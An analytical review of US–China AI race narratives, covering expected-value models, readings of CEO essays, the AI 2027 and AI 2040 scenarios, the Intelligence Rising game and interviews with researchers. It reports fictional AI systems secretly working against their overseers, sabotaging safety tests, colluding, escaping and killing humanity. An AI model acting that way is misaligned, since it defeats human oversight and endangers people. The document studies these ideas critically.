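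In this example, the United States always gets there first if it hurries, which gives an expected value of 0.80. If it takes its time and China is not racing, the value is 0.95. If it takes its time and China is racing, each country has an even chance of winning, so the value is the average of 0.95 and 0.4 × 0.80, or about 0.64. Taking its time is therefore better only if the chance that China is racing is below about 48 per cent.

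| Risk added by haste | Value of hurrying | Value of taking time if the chance that China is racing is 20% | 50% | 80% | Hurrying is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 15 points | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 30 points | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 87% |

Two people can therefore agree on the chance that China is racing and still give opposite advice. If both put it at 50 per cent, the one who expects haste to add 5 percentage points of risk should hurry, and the one who expects it to add 30 should not. The advice also depends heavily on how they value a Chinese victory. If haste adds 15 points of risk, someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster should hurry once the chance of a race passes 32 per cent, while someone who values it at 0.8 should wait until the chance is about 97 per cent.

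So far the example has assumed that hurrying does not affect China. Suppose instead that an American sprint always makes China race too, and that the United States then wins only 80 per cent of the time. If nothing else changes, the value of hurrying falls to 0.70, and with 15 points of added risk the threshold rises from 48 to 78 per cent. Rendall and colleagues worry about provoking a race in this way.

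Amodei's plan is a compromise between hurrying and taking full time. Suppose that slowing down only within the lead removes 10 of the 15 points and leaves China a 10 per cent chance of overtaking if it is racing. The compromise is then better than hurrying whether or not China is racing, and better than taking full time once the chance that China is racing exceeds about 20 per cent. If such a short slowdown removes only 3 points, because safety research needs many years, the compromise is best only when that chance is between roughly 45 and 59 per cent. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei matters here.

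### How scholars have read these texts

Close reading can show that a prominent person made an argument, what the argument depends on and, if the texts are dated, how it changed. Scholars who work with very few texts sometimes also draw conclusions about what a company's employees think or whether the argument changed a policy, which close reading cannot show.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000 words). It uses critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording creates authority and what a text leaves out, and finds four habits in both essays. Altman and Amodei deny that they are prophets and then prophesy. They present AGI as the natural next step in history, and they admit risks without becoming less optimistic. They also imply that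 their companies are essential to the future they describe, without presenting those companies as businesses.

Barkett argues that the two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, so what their leaders have in common must come at least partly from the companies' position. He allows that imitation or shared market pressure may contribute. But the study doesn't compare the leaders with anyone in a different position. A retired scientist writing a hopeful essay for the general public might do most of the same things, in which case the genre would explain them.

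Barkett writes that the essays leave out futures in which AGI develops at a different pace. By the time of the letter of September 2026, two years later, both men publicly favoured such a future while still running the same companies, so their position had not prevented them from imagining it. The idea that the companies are essential has lasted better. Amodei wants governments to be involved, but in his plan the leading companies still work out the common standards.

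*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) covers a wider range of opinion, using one text for each of three groups. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute represents people who fear human extinction, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists, and a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute represents scholars concerned with present harms such as surveillance and bias. The paper compares the views expressed in each text on which future is desirable, who wins and loses, where AI fits in the history of technology, and how much control people have.

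The extinction group wants international action to halt or strictly regulate AI, Andreessen treats regulators as obstacles to builders, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. But large differences were likely, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose prominent manifestos from groups they had already separated by their attitudes to risk. They also say that all three narratives present the future of AI as predetermined. This does not fit their own findings very well, since one group asks for an "off switch" and another, in their reading, treats AI as something people can reshape or reject.

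The choice of texts also makes the paper less useful for studying geopolitics. The sample omits "Why AI Will Save the World", which contains Andreessen's fullest argument about China, and relations between states are not among the four topics. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention that accelerationists see regulation as a threat to geopolitical advantage, but they don't explain what kind of advantage accelerationists mean.

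Amadori and colleagues use many more sources, sorting statements from essays, company documents and research papers into three doctrines. According to the *dominance doctrine*, the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. According to the *extinction doctrine*, superintelligence will escape human control. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over much human work without giving any country the power to defeat all the others. Believers in the first two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it, so evidence of rapid progress cannot show which group is right.

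The paper has no methods section and does not count how many experts hold each view, so it is more useful for understanding the arguments than for judging how common they are. One of its authors, Andrea Miotti, leads ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, although the paper presents all three doctrines thoroughly. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines, and the essays support this. In his September letter, Amodei favors dominance when he discusses China but fears losing control when he discusses AI agents. Andreessen's expectations of the technology are closest to the replacement doctrine, but he wants American AI to dominate the world as much as Aschenbrenner does.

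## Written scenarios and simulated crises

A *scenario* is a dated story about the future, and its writer has to decide who acts, when and why. The essays on AI leadership leave out most of the events they depend on. A writer can argue that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate without explaining what its rival does in the meantime. A forecast such as "a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030" leaves out even more, because it doesn't describe what leads up to AGI. In his essay, Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal American AI secrets. A scenario writer who includes that theft also has to decide which model the spies take, why they don't wait for a better one, and what the President does the next day, which lets readers dispute each decision.

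Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks people should test their own policy proposals by working through them step by step in a written scenario. He calls this "scenario scrutiny", and told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when tested this way. Role-playing exercises serve a similar purpose, but the players make the decisions.

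### The theft, the lead and the fork in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the most likely course of events, one period at a time. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and discarded their first complete version. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026.

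At that point China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because export controls have kept it short of chips. Its leader, who has always distrusted software companies, begins merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a guarded data centre at a nuclear power station. His spies could steal OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, by copying its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. But OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft, so they will probably get only one chance. They wait for Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms, and steal it in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The US President retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

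By August, DeepCent is only two months behind. But recursive self-improvement is under way, and OpenBrain's AI systems now make its algorithmic research 25 times faster, up from 10 times in June, so its two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. If the systems made research only 3 times faster, the lead would equal six months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times slower or faster during 2027 than in their story.

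The American government takes control of OpenBrain gradually. In February, officials consider nationalising the company, but advisers from the technology industry talk the President out of it. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and employees soon need security clearances. By August the White House has contingency plans to attack data centres in China and to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, compares OpenBrain's arrangement with the government to a defence contractor's. Diplomats also sketch an arms control treaty. China is losing and wants one, but Washington would rather increase its lead.

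In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is ambiguous, and the main argument against stopping is that its rival DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the story has two endings, one for each possible result.

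If the committee votes to carry on, China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President refuses because the United States is winning. The two countries' AI systems, which by now serve neither country, persuade both armed forces to build new weapons. The systems then broker a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and loses its lead. The government merges five trailing companies into the project, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent and lets it pull ahead again. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one, but neither government is willing to be seen giving in. *AI 2027* then has the President decide to pursue outright victory. AI systems again negotiate the peace,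 and this time the Chinese system betrays its own government. By 2030 the Communist Party has fallen and a world government has formed under obvious American control.

The "slowdown" is a pause of a few months in a race the United States goes on to win. Human diplomats do not reach an agreement by themselves in either ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they did not recommend either path, although they thought slowing down was the better choice.

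Some of the story's predictions can already be checked. Alexander points out that coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, much as predicted. The geopolitical predictions have less support so far. In the story, China's leaders are merging the country's AI research by mid-2026. Rendall and colleagues saw little public sign of a Chinese race that year, though a secret one would be hard to detect.

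### A deal with China in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China, which the project calls Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

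Alexander, who wrote parts of the new scenario, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The writers stipulate that the American government makes wise choices, but every other country has to act in its own interests, including by cheating. China agrees to the deal partly because it shares American fears about losing control of AI, and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

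Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both would like to break it. It relies on tracking chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. The two governments put inspectors in the factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies also have to publish how they train their most advanced models, though customers' conversations stay private.

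Both sides would keep accumulating computing power under the deal, so if it broke down after several years, each could restart the race with ten or a hundred times as many chips. To address this danger, Kokotajlo proposes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* letting each country destroy the other's new data centres. The United States might build some of its new centres in Mongolia, and China might build some in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bombing a nuclear power's territory.

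The deal has to cover economic growth too. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within a decade, and the United States could overpower China. The two countries therefore agree to limit AI-driven growth to zones that both can monitor. In the mid-2030s they stop improving AI at roughly the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

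Alexander argues that even two governments capable of all this are unlikely to sustain a permanent ban on superintelligence, because arms control agreements rarely last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China could also be training a dangerous system on the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips, which the project thinks would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors cannot find it.

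The project estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo thinks even then there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. He still recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### What the forecasters changed their minds about

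The forecast dates changed, though less than the titles suggest. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they all thought it would probably arrive later than in the story. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers by a year and a half. A year later, Kokotajlo expected AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028.

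In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Within a month of publication, he told Lawfare that he might regret this. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because voters want that regardless of China and Beijing is more likely to join a system that already exists. He adds that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. A petition from about 1,000 AI company employees also encouraged him.

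The last of his reasons matters most for the race narrative. In *AI 2027*, a few months of caution are enough for DeepCent to catch up and keep advancing on its own. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States would lose much less of its lead by pausing, and Amodei's rule that it should slow down only as much as its lead allows is stricter than it needs to be. But China may depend less on American research as its own AI systems begin to automate research. The case for unilateral regulation depends heavily on the empirical question of how much Chinese developers could do without American models to learn from.

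Kokotajlo is also more pessimistic about how long safety research will take. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a trustworthy model about three months after the vote. In the 2026 interview, he treated the idea of solving the problem in three months as absurd. The earlier ending described the most likely way for things to go well and was never a plan, so this is not quite a reversal.

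### Objections to the deal

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to the story's politics. The story depends on American leaders believing by 2028 that superintelligence is near and that AI policy is inseparable from policy towards China. Most politicians see these as separate subjects. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's 2025 AI policy, said in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. The project can reply that the story deliberately gives America good judgement to show where it would lead. That is a fair defence of a recommendation, but assuming good judgement makes the deal less likely, and the low probability reflects this.

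The same reader asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. *AI 2027* included a version of this, so its absence from the sequel is surprising. Kokotajlo has a reason to avoid it, because he thinks a single government project would concentrate far too much power. He would therefore advise a president against nationalisation, but it's unclear why a president who had just won an election by attacking AI companies would listen.

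Arms control specialists have doubts about inspection. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain there that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Plan A allows this exposure and requires companies to publish their research. The main dispute is whether governments would allow it too, and chip-tracking technology cannot settle that.

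Counting chips is also easier than judging whether an AI system is safe. In one scene of *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect that DeepCent's model is deceiving its owners. They offer the Chinese a set of tests, the model passes, and the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests. Under Plan A, both governments would see far more of each other's research, but they could still disagree about an ambiguous result. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could fail, including the collapse of the initial treaty.

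In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. She worries mainly about what governments will do, and she thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when each side is guessing what the other has. Kokotajlo agrees with her about openness but not about speed, because he worries mainly about what the AI systems will do.

### Intelligence Rising

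Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about AI and world politics. Separate teams play governments and AI companies, whereas in a written scenario one group of people invents the behaviour of every government. Each turn, the teams divide limited resources between making AI more capable, making it safer, and other aims. A "technology tree" sets out which breakthroughs are within reach, and a moderator decides what follows from the players' choices.

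At a session in Paris that TIME attended, the 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but the teams kept racing. Eventually one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

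Players in other games have tried to cooperate more often than the Paris session alone would suggest. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, published an analysis with Shahar Avin and colleagues in 2024 that drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In those games, races were destabilising, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises often changed the course of play. But international agreements also came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

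In the Paris game, the players chose to block chip exports and neglect safety, but the designers wrote the rules that made AI progress fast and neglecting safety fatal. The designers believe that powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. The extinction at the end is not evidence for these beliefs, and neither are the results of 43 games, because all of them were played under rules that assume the beliefs are true.

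The players' choices are better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Someone on the American team might be doing what they would do as president, what they expect a real president to do, or whatever seems likely to win the game. To tell these apart, the organisers could ask players beforehand how they expect governments to behave, and then run some games with slow AI progress or safety research that takes few resources. If teams raced just as hard under those rules, they probably brought the race narrative into the game themselves, but if they stopped, the original game's design would explain most of the racing.

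Such changes would suit researchers better than the game's organisers. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong. A game can teach that lesson very well and still be a poor way to find out what people believed before playing.

Governments have run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process for the arrival of AGI, in which officials played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, but the exercise shows that some senior officials were taking AGI seriously the same year Washington first restricted chip sales to China. TIME gives only the year, so it is unclear whether the exercise began before the restrictions.

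### Detail, precision and Lindsay's criticism

Adding details to a story can make it easier to believe, even though each one makes the story less likely to come true. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off, both in that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although its version required an extra event.

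*AI 2027* encourages the same mistake with details such as its 25 servers and 6–4 vote. An experiment could test this by giving one group the whole story and another a single sentence about the theft, then asking both how likely the theft is. Kokotajlo and his colleagues warn that they are describing one of many possible futures, but only in a few lines alongside a story of about 50 pages.

In a broader attack, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, accuses many of those who repeat such talk of "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for whether it is true. He argues that AI companies and defence contractors benefit from both the hopes and the fears about AGI, and that the extrapolations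 in *AI 2027* create an "illusion of precision".

The charge of false precision has some support. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues corrected a graph in *AI 2027* because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. The story had seemed just as convincing with the wrong curve. But people can find this kind of mistake only in a forecast that gives numbers.

Lindsay's point about motives fits companies better than this project. Plan A would force the leading AI companies to publish their research secrets and let competitors catch up, which a proposal meant to serve those companies would be unlikely to do. Lindsay also finds contradictions in a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, and says that anything follows from a contradiction. But his examples are not really contradictory. Leaders could be unable to trust their intelligence reports while their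 weapons become more accurate.

He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks computers cannot care about anything and so cannot exercise judgement. Even if computers cannot care, this doesn't refute the scenarios, because their intelligence explosion requires only that AI can do AI research. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI was already doing so.

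Lindsay is more convincing about politics. He describes war as bargaining between people who are willing to kill and die, and better data or faster planning does not change that. *AI 2027* is weakest here. Its AI systems divide up the universe in a quick negotiation, and the Chinese state falls in a bloodless coup that the systems have planned for years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that predicting such systems is like guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Once superintelligence appears, it can solve almost any political problem the plot requires, so readers can learn very little from the later chapters about how real states would behave. The earlier chapters, in which frightened officials make decisions with poor information, are much more useful.

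Lindsay also worries that investors will lose faith in AI and cause a financial crisis, which doesn't happen in either of the project's stories. Writing several scenarios is one way to cover such cases. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls, and Europe gains by building on open-source models. CFG consulted outside experts and existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so its work is not fully independent. But in "Plateau" nobody reaches AGI, and the countries that make good use of ordinary AI do well.

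## What interviews and fieldwork with AI developers find

A small number of people wrote the essays and scenarios, and most of them wanted to persuade someone. Thousands of others build AI systems without publishing a view on China, so researchers have to ask them what they expect. Several researchers did so in 2025 and 2026, but they asked mostly about the technology or jobs, so the interviews contain less about relations between states than you would expect from their number.

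### Loud and quiet futuring

The media scholar Andreas Hepp has done the fieldwork closest to this subject. He spent part of 2025 at Stanford University, where, according to ZeMKI's *Andreas Hepp Visiting Scholar at Stanford University* (2025), he worked with the Silicon Valley Archives and continued his "media ethnographic" research in the San Francisco Bay Area. His article *The imaginative landscape of AI* (2026), which appeared in *Media, Culture & Society* in May, uses "landscape" to mean the whole set of visions, positions and conflicts that people connect with AI.

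Hepp argues that earlier research on AI and power concentrated on *loud futuring*, the visions of the future that large technology firms put out. He also studied *quiet futuring*, which goes on in the groups and communities around those firms. In his view, studying the firms alone is not enough to understand Silicon Valley's ideas about AI. According to a summary by ZeMKI (2026), his research centre at the University of Bremen, quiet futuring happens in places the groups have made their own and within particular networks of people. The talk there "thickens" around certain subjects, mainly the possible futures of AGI, job loss and AI geopolitics.

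Hepp's terms "loud" and "quiet" distinguish speakers and settings, not degrees of sincerity. Someone at a small gathering may be repeating what a chief executive published that week, and the executive may believe it. Many people also take part in both settings, working for a large company by day and meeting friends from other companies in the evening. A researcher would need Amodei's or Altman's private correspondence to find out whether he believes what he writes about China, and fieldwork among community groups does not provide it.

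Hepp is interested in these groups because he thinks they shape technology before most people have heard of it. He calls them *pioneer communities*. ZeMKI's project description, *ComAI P1* (2026), defines them as groups that create "social horizons" for future AI by imagining and experimenting. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) argued that the "Californian Ideology", Silicon Valley's faith in solving social problems with technology, grew out of a wider internet culture that included hackers and believers in technical merit, and not simply out of companies defending their market position. Companies could likewise have adopted the race narrative from pioneer communities, or the communities could have picked it up from companies. A few months of fieldwork cannot settle which happened; that would require dating the narrative's appearance in each setting.

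Geopolitics is one of the three main subjects, even though software developers could easily have left world politics to policymakers in Washington. Its prominence does not mean that developers agree about it. An engineer who thinks the United States must beat China and one who thinks the race is an excuse for avoiding regulation are both talking about AI geopolitics.

During the fieldwork, Hepp wrote on Bluesky that the landscape was "fragmented, diverse, and highly contradictory". By the time of the article, he had concluded that it may look fragmented at first but forms a coherent whole. The two descriptions are compatible if the communities ask the same questions but disagree about the answers. That would be weaker coherence than Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary requires, since her definition is about a future that people collectively want.

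The project's early findings included the criticism that the opportunities and risks of AI were fuelling a race, and that people in it often lost sight of what kind of society they wanted to live in. "Race" here could equally mean a contest between companies or between countries, and other interviews suggest that the difference is important.

### How Hepp put the question

One of the project's interviews is public. On 22 August 2025, Hepp interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and agreed to donate the transcript to the public domain. The conversation had three parts: Tang's background, the imaginative landscape of AI, and Tang's own view of the technology (Hepp and Tang, 2025).

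Hepp began the middle part with an open question about who was shaping the landscape, giving "institutions, companies, movements" as examples. Tang named three schools of thought: people who weigh catastrophic risks and long-term benefits, people who argue from rights and justice, and advocates of open innovation. Tang listed no governments, though one of the people named had worked on AI policy at the White House. States came up only when Hepp asked, "What about the 'AI race'—U.S. vs. China and others?" In the copy on Tang's archive, SayIt (2025), Hepp then asked, "And China's position?"

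These were two of about seventeen questions, and the first question's wording introduced both the idea of a race and its two main contestants. Tang kept the idea of a race but thought it was mainly over diffusion and standards, and that the "vertical dash to a singleton" (a single power that controls everything) mattered less. In Tang's view, most countries want AI that they can adjust and govern themselves, so whoever offers it will set the norms, much as the internet's basic protocols became the standard everywhere. Tang expected China to seek leadership in standards, as it had with 5G mobile networks. The United States had more computing power and often the stronger models, but China's open models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, had already mattered for diffusion.

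In one of the clearest statements of the diffusion race, Tang argued that openness improves security where defence is easier than attack, a condition that often goes unmentioned. Tang gave the example of encryption, which the United States once treated as a munition under its export controls, and which became more secure through open algorithms and public testing. Tang accepted that the argument fails where attack is easier, and said that, as far as Tang knew, OpenAI had delayed some open models until it could make them less useful for biological and cyber attacks. A country that wants to win by giving its models away therefore needs to know which dangerous uses favour the attacker, and that can change as the models improve.

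Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, is a poor guide to what engineers in San Francisco think, and acknowledged this by observing that some Bay Area laboratories still saw a vertical race to superintelligence. Tang also had a stake in openness, having launched a project for open safety tools with Yann LeCun and Eric Schmidt. The published text seems to have had some editing, since most answers open with a sentence like a headline and Tang at one point refers back to a *Forbes* article that does not come up earlier. The transcript is therefore better evidence of how Hepp asked about geopolitics than of how people speak off guard.

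### Competition between laboratories

Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives in San Francisco, interviewed AI researchers off the record to hear their unguarded views. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she would talk for an hour with a researcher from one of the leading laboratories, sometimes a friend and sometimes a stranger, and ask for their broad views on AI and its effect on the world. She also asked what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), the essay that drew on these conversations, Sun describes a pessimism about workers that "doomers" and accelerationists share.

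Sun also asked her interviewees why they kept building something they thought would do so much damage. Many hoped for cures and abundance. Others thought somebody would build AGI regardless, so it might as well be them. Sun sums up this reasoning as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it."

This is the logic of the race narrative, but here "they" are other American companies rather than the Chinese. In Sun's example, a worried employee of Anthropic stays because OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic. An American law could in principle restrain all four companies, but not a Chinese laboratory. People who want to race because of American competitors should therefore welcome domestic regulation that binds all the companies equally, while people who want to race because of China may oppose it. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both can be put as "if we stop, someone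 worse will win".

A more systematic set of interviews has the same emphasis. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

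Most of the interview was about how AI might come to do AI research and what companies would then do with it. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend, for instance on the company. In 12 interviews, people said companies would keep the systems secret to avoid helping competitors. In 10, they cited the shortage of computing power, since a company could use what it has either to serve customers or to speed up its own research. A start-up founder disagreed, saying that holding back a model is expensive because laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue.

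None of the questions mentioned a rival state. The interviewers defined "frontier AI company" as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves out every Chinese developer. They asked whether people had read *AI 2027*, whose plot centers on a Chinese theft and an American response, but their summary for anyone who had not read it covered only the AI systems and their growing abilities, not China. Because the questions were about something else, the interviews don't show that these researchers were unconcerned about Beijing.

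### What researchers expected governments to do

In seven of the interviews, people suggested that a government might stop a company from keeping its most capable systems to itself. One employee of a leading company expected the FBI to raid the offices. Others imagined a slower process of evaluations, reporting requirements and guaranteed access for government agencies. In these conversations, "internal" use generally meant that the public had no access to a model, but the company could still share it with the government. A country could therefore have a secret national lead in AI without nationalising anything, if a company let officials use what it withheld from customers.

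Interviewees disagreed about whether such a lead would last. In six interviews, people worried about a concentration of power, in which a company, a country or some other group automates AI research and nobody can catch up. One former employee of a leading company described a "winner-take-all" dynamic in which the first to get there gains permanent control. This is the same idea as a decisive strategic advantage, though several of those who feared it may have been thinking of a company. People in three interviews doubted that anyone could keep the secrets for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal, and other laboratories make the same discoveries independently. These numbers are far too small to show which opinion is more common, but they show that the disagreement found in the essays also exists among people who build or study the systems.

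In an optional final question, the interviewers asked about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Where relevant, they mentioned a statement from a meeting of scientists in Beijing that had called for a similar rule. Field and colleagues report the answers on such "red lines" together, and the researchers they interviewed were split. One at a leading company thought verification would be "a nightmare". Another difficulty was defining self-improvement, since ordinary programming tools already help make AI run faster. Some believed enforcement would require an authoritarian level of surveillance. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far AI research had been automated.

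The objection about definitions is weaker against the AI Futures Project's plan, which starts by counting chips. It applies fully to the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026, because a regulator would have to decide how much AI help in AI research is too much. But the preference for transparency fits his September plan, which begins with outside evaluation. The interviews took place a year before that plan, and they suggest that at least some researchers were already open to outside evaluation.

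### Reports from China

The most direct evidence about China, the supposed rival, comes from one of the 25 interviewees, a professor at a Chinese university. The professor had written about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and said people there did not think it was possible. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and want to use AI to make money. Field and colleagues warn that their evidence on other countries is too limited for firm conclusions.

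If the description is right, the two countries were in different races in 2025, with the Americans trying to automate AI research and the Chinese trying to sell products. That would put China closer to Tang's diffusion race and support Rendall and colleagues, who saw few public signs of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But the professor was reporting on other people. Weibo users don't decide what DeepSeek researches, and nobody in the sample worked for a Chinese AI company. A commercial focus can also change quickly if a government wants it to.

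The professor's account still has some value, because it is hard to see what the professor gained by telling an American interviewer that Chinese companies mostly want to make money. An American executive who describes China as a dangerous competitor, by contrast, may be hoping for subsidies or lighter rules.

### Who was most confident

Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while the academics were more divided, and several of them expected major obstacles. This doesn't fit the certainty trough, the idea that people who run the experiments have more doubts than people who only hear about the results.

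Interviewees gave several explanations for this. One who had left a leading company thought insiders were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail, one after another. Academics pointed to their own profession's habits, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical interviewees observed that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

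These could all be true. The last fits the proviso to the trough, because a company researcher who owns shares both produces the knowledge and profits from it. Later events, such as the self-improvement that Amodei reported in September 2026, have supported the insiders' view of the technology.

The prediction that AI developers are overconfident about geopolitics in particular remains untested, because the interviewers did not ask the 25 interviewees how sure they were about world politics. Developers who are right about automation may still be wrong about how states behave.

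### Private talk and company statements

What researchers say privately about the technology resembles what their employers publish. Researchers at leading companies told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged it. One was impressed by how openly the leaders brought up the dangers. Barkett, who compared essays by Altman and Amodei, attributes what the two leaders have in common partly to their position. But because these ideas circulate so freely inside the companies, the leaders could equally have picked them up from their employees.

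The contrast is greater on competition. In their essays, leaders justify speed mostly by citing China, while the researchers in Sun's account justify their own part in it by citing a nearby competitor. Sun offers a possible explanation. She says that in their early years the laboratories directed their messages at investors and potential hires, and that an executive who cared little about safety might have pretended to care because the best researchers did. By the same reasoning, warnings about China may be meant mainly for officials, who control chip exports and permits for power stations, and be less relevant to an engineer choosing between job offers.

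This is plausible but far from proven. Sun's conversations were about jobs, hopes and guilt, and someone who is asked why they personally build AI will naturally talk about employers. The same person might have immediately talked about China if asked why the United States should not slow down. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question, such as "If every American company agreed to slow down, would you support it?" People who say yes are mainly worried about rival companies, and those who say no can then be asked whether China is the reason.

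Sun does give one case in which a belief about states affected a company's actions. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies and the Chinese government although it would profit from doing so, and she attributes this to its principles about authoritarian governments. She argues that so few people build the most advanced AI that their personal philosophies can decide who gets it. If so, a survey of thousands of engineers could miss the beliefs that matter most, which are those of a handful of executives. Researchers have some influence too, since they are scarce and can leave, but Sun's examples of people changing jobs mostly involve money and security.

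### How far the interviews can be trusted

Interviewers in these projects differed in how much they put into people's mouths, and this affects what each set of answers can show.

| Interviews | What the interviewer asked about states | What people said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hepp and Tang | Named the "AI race" and both main countries | Tang accepted a race but made it one over standards and diffusion |
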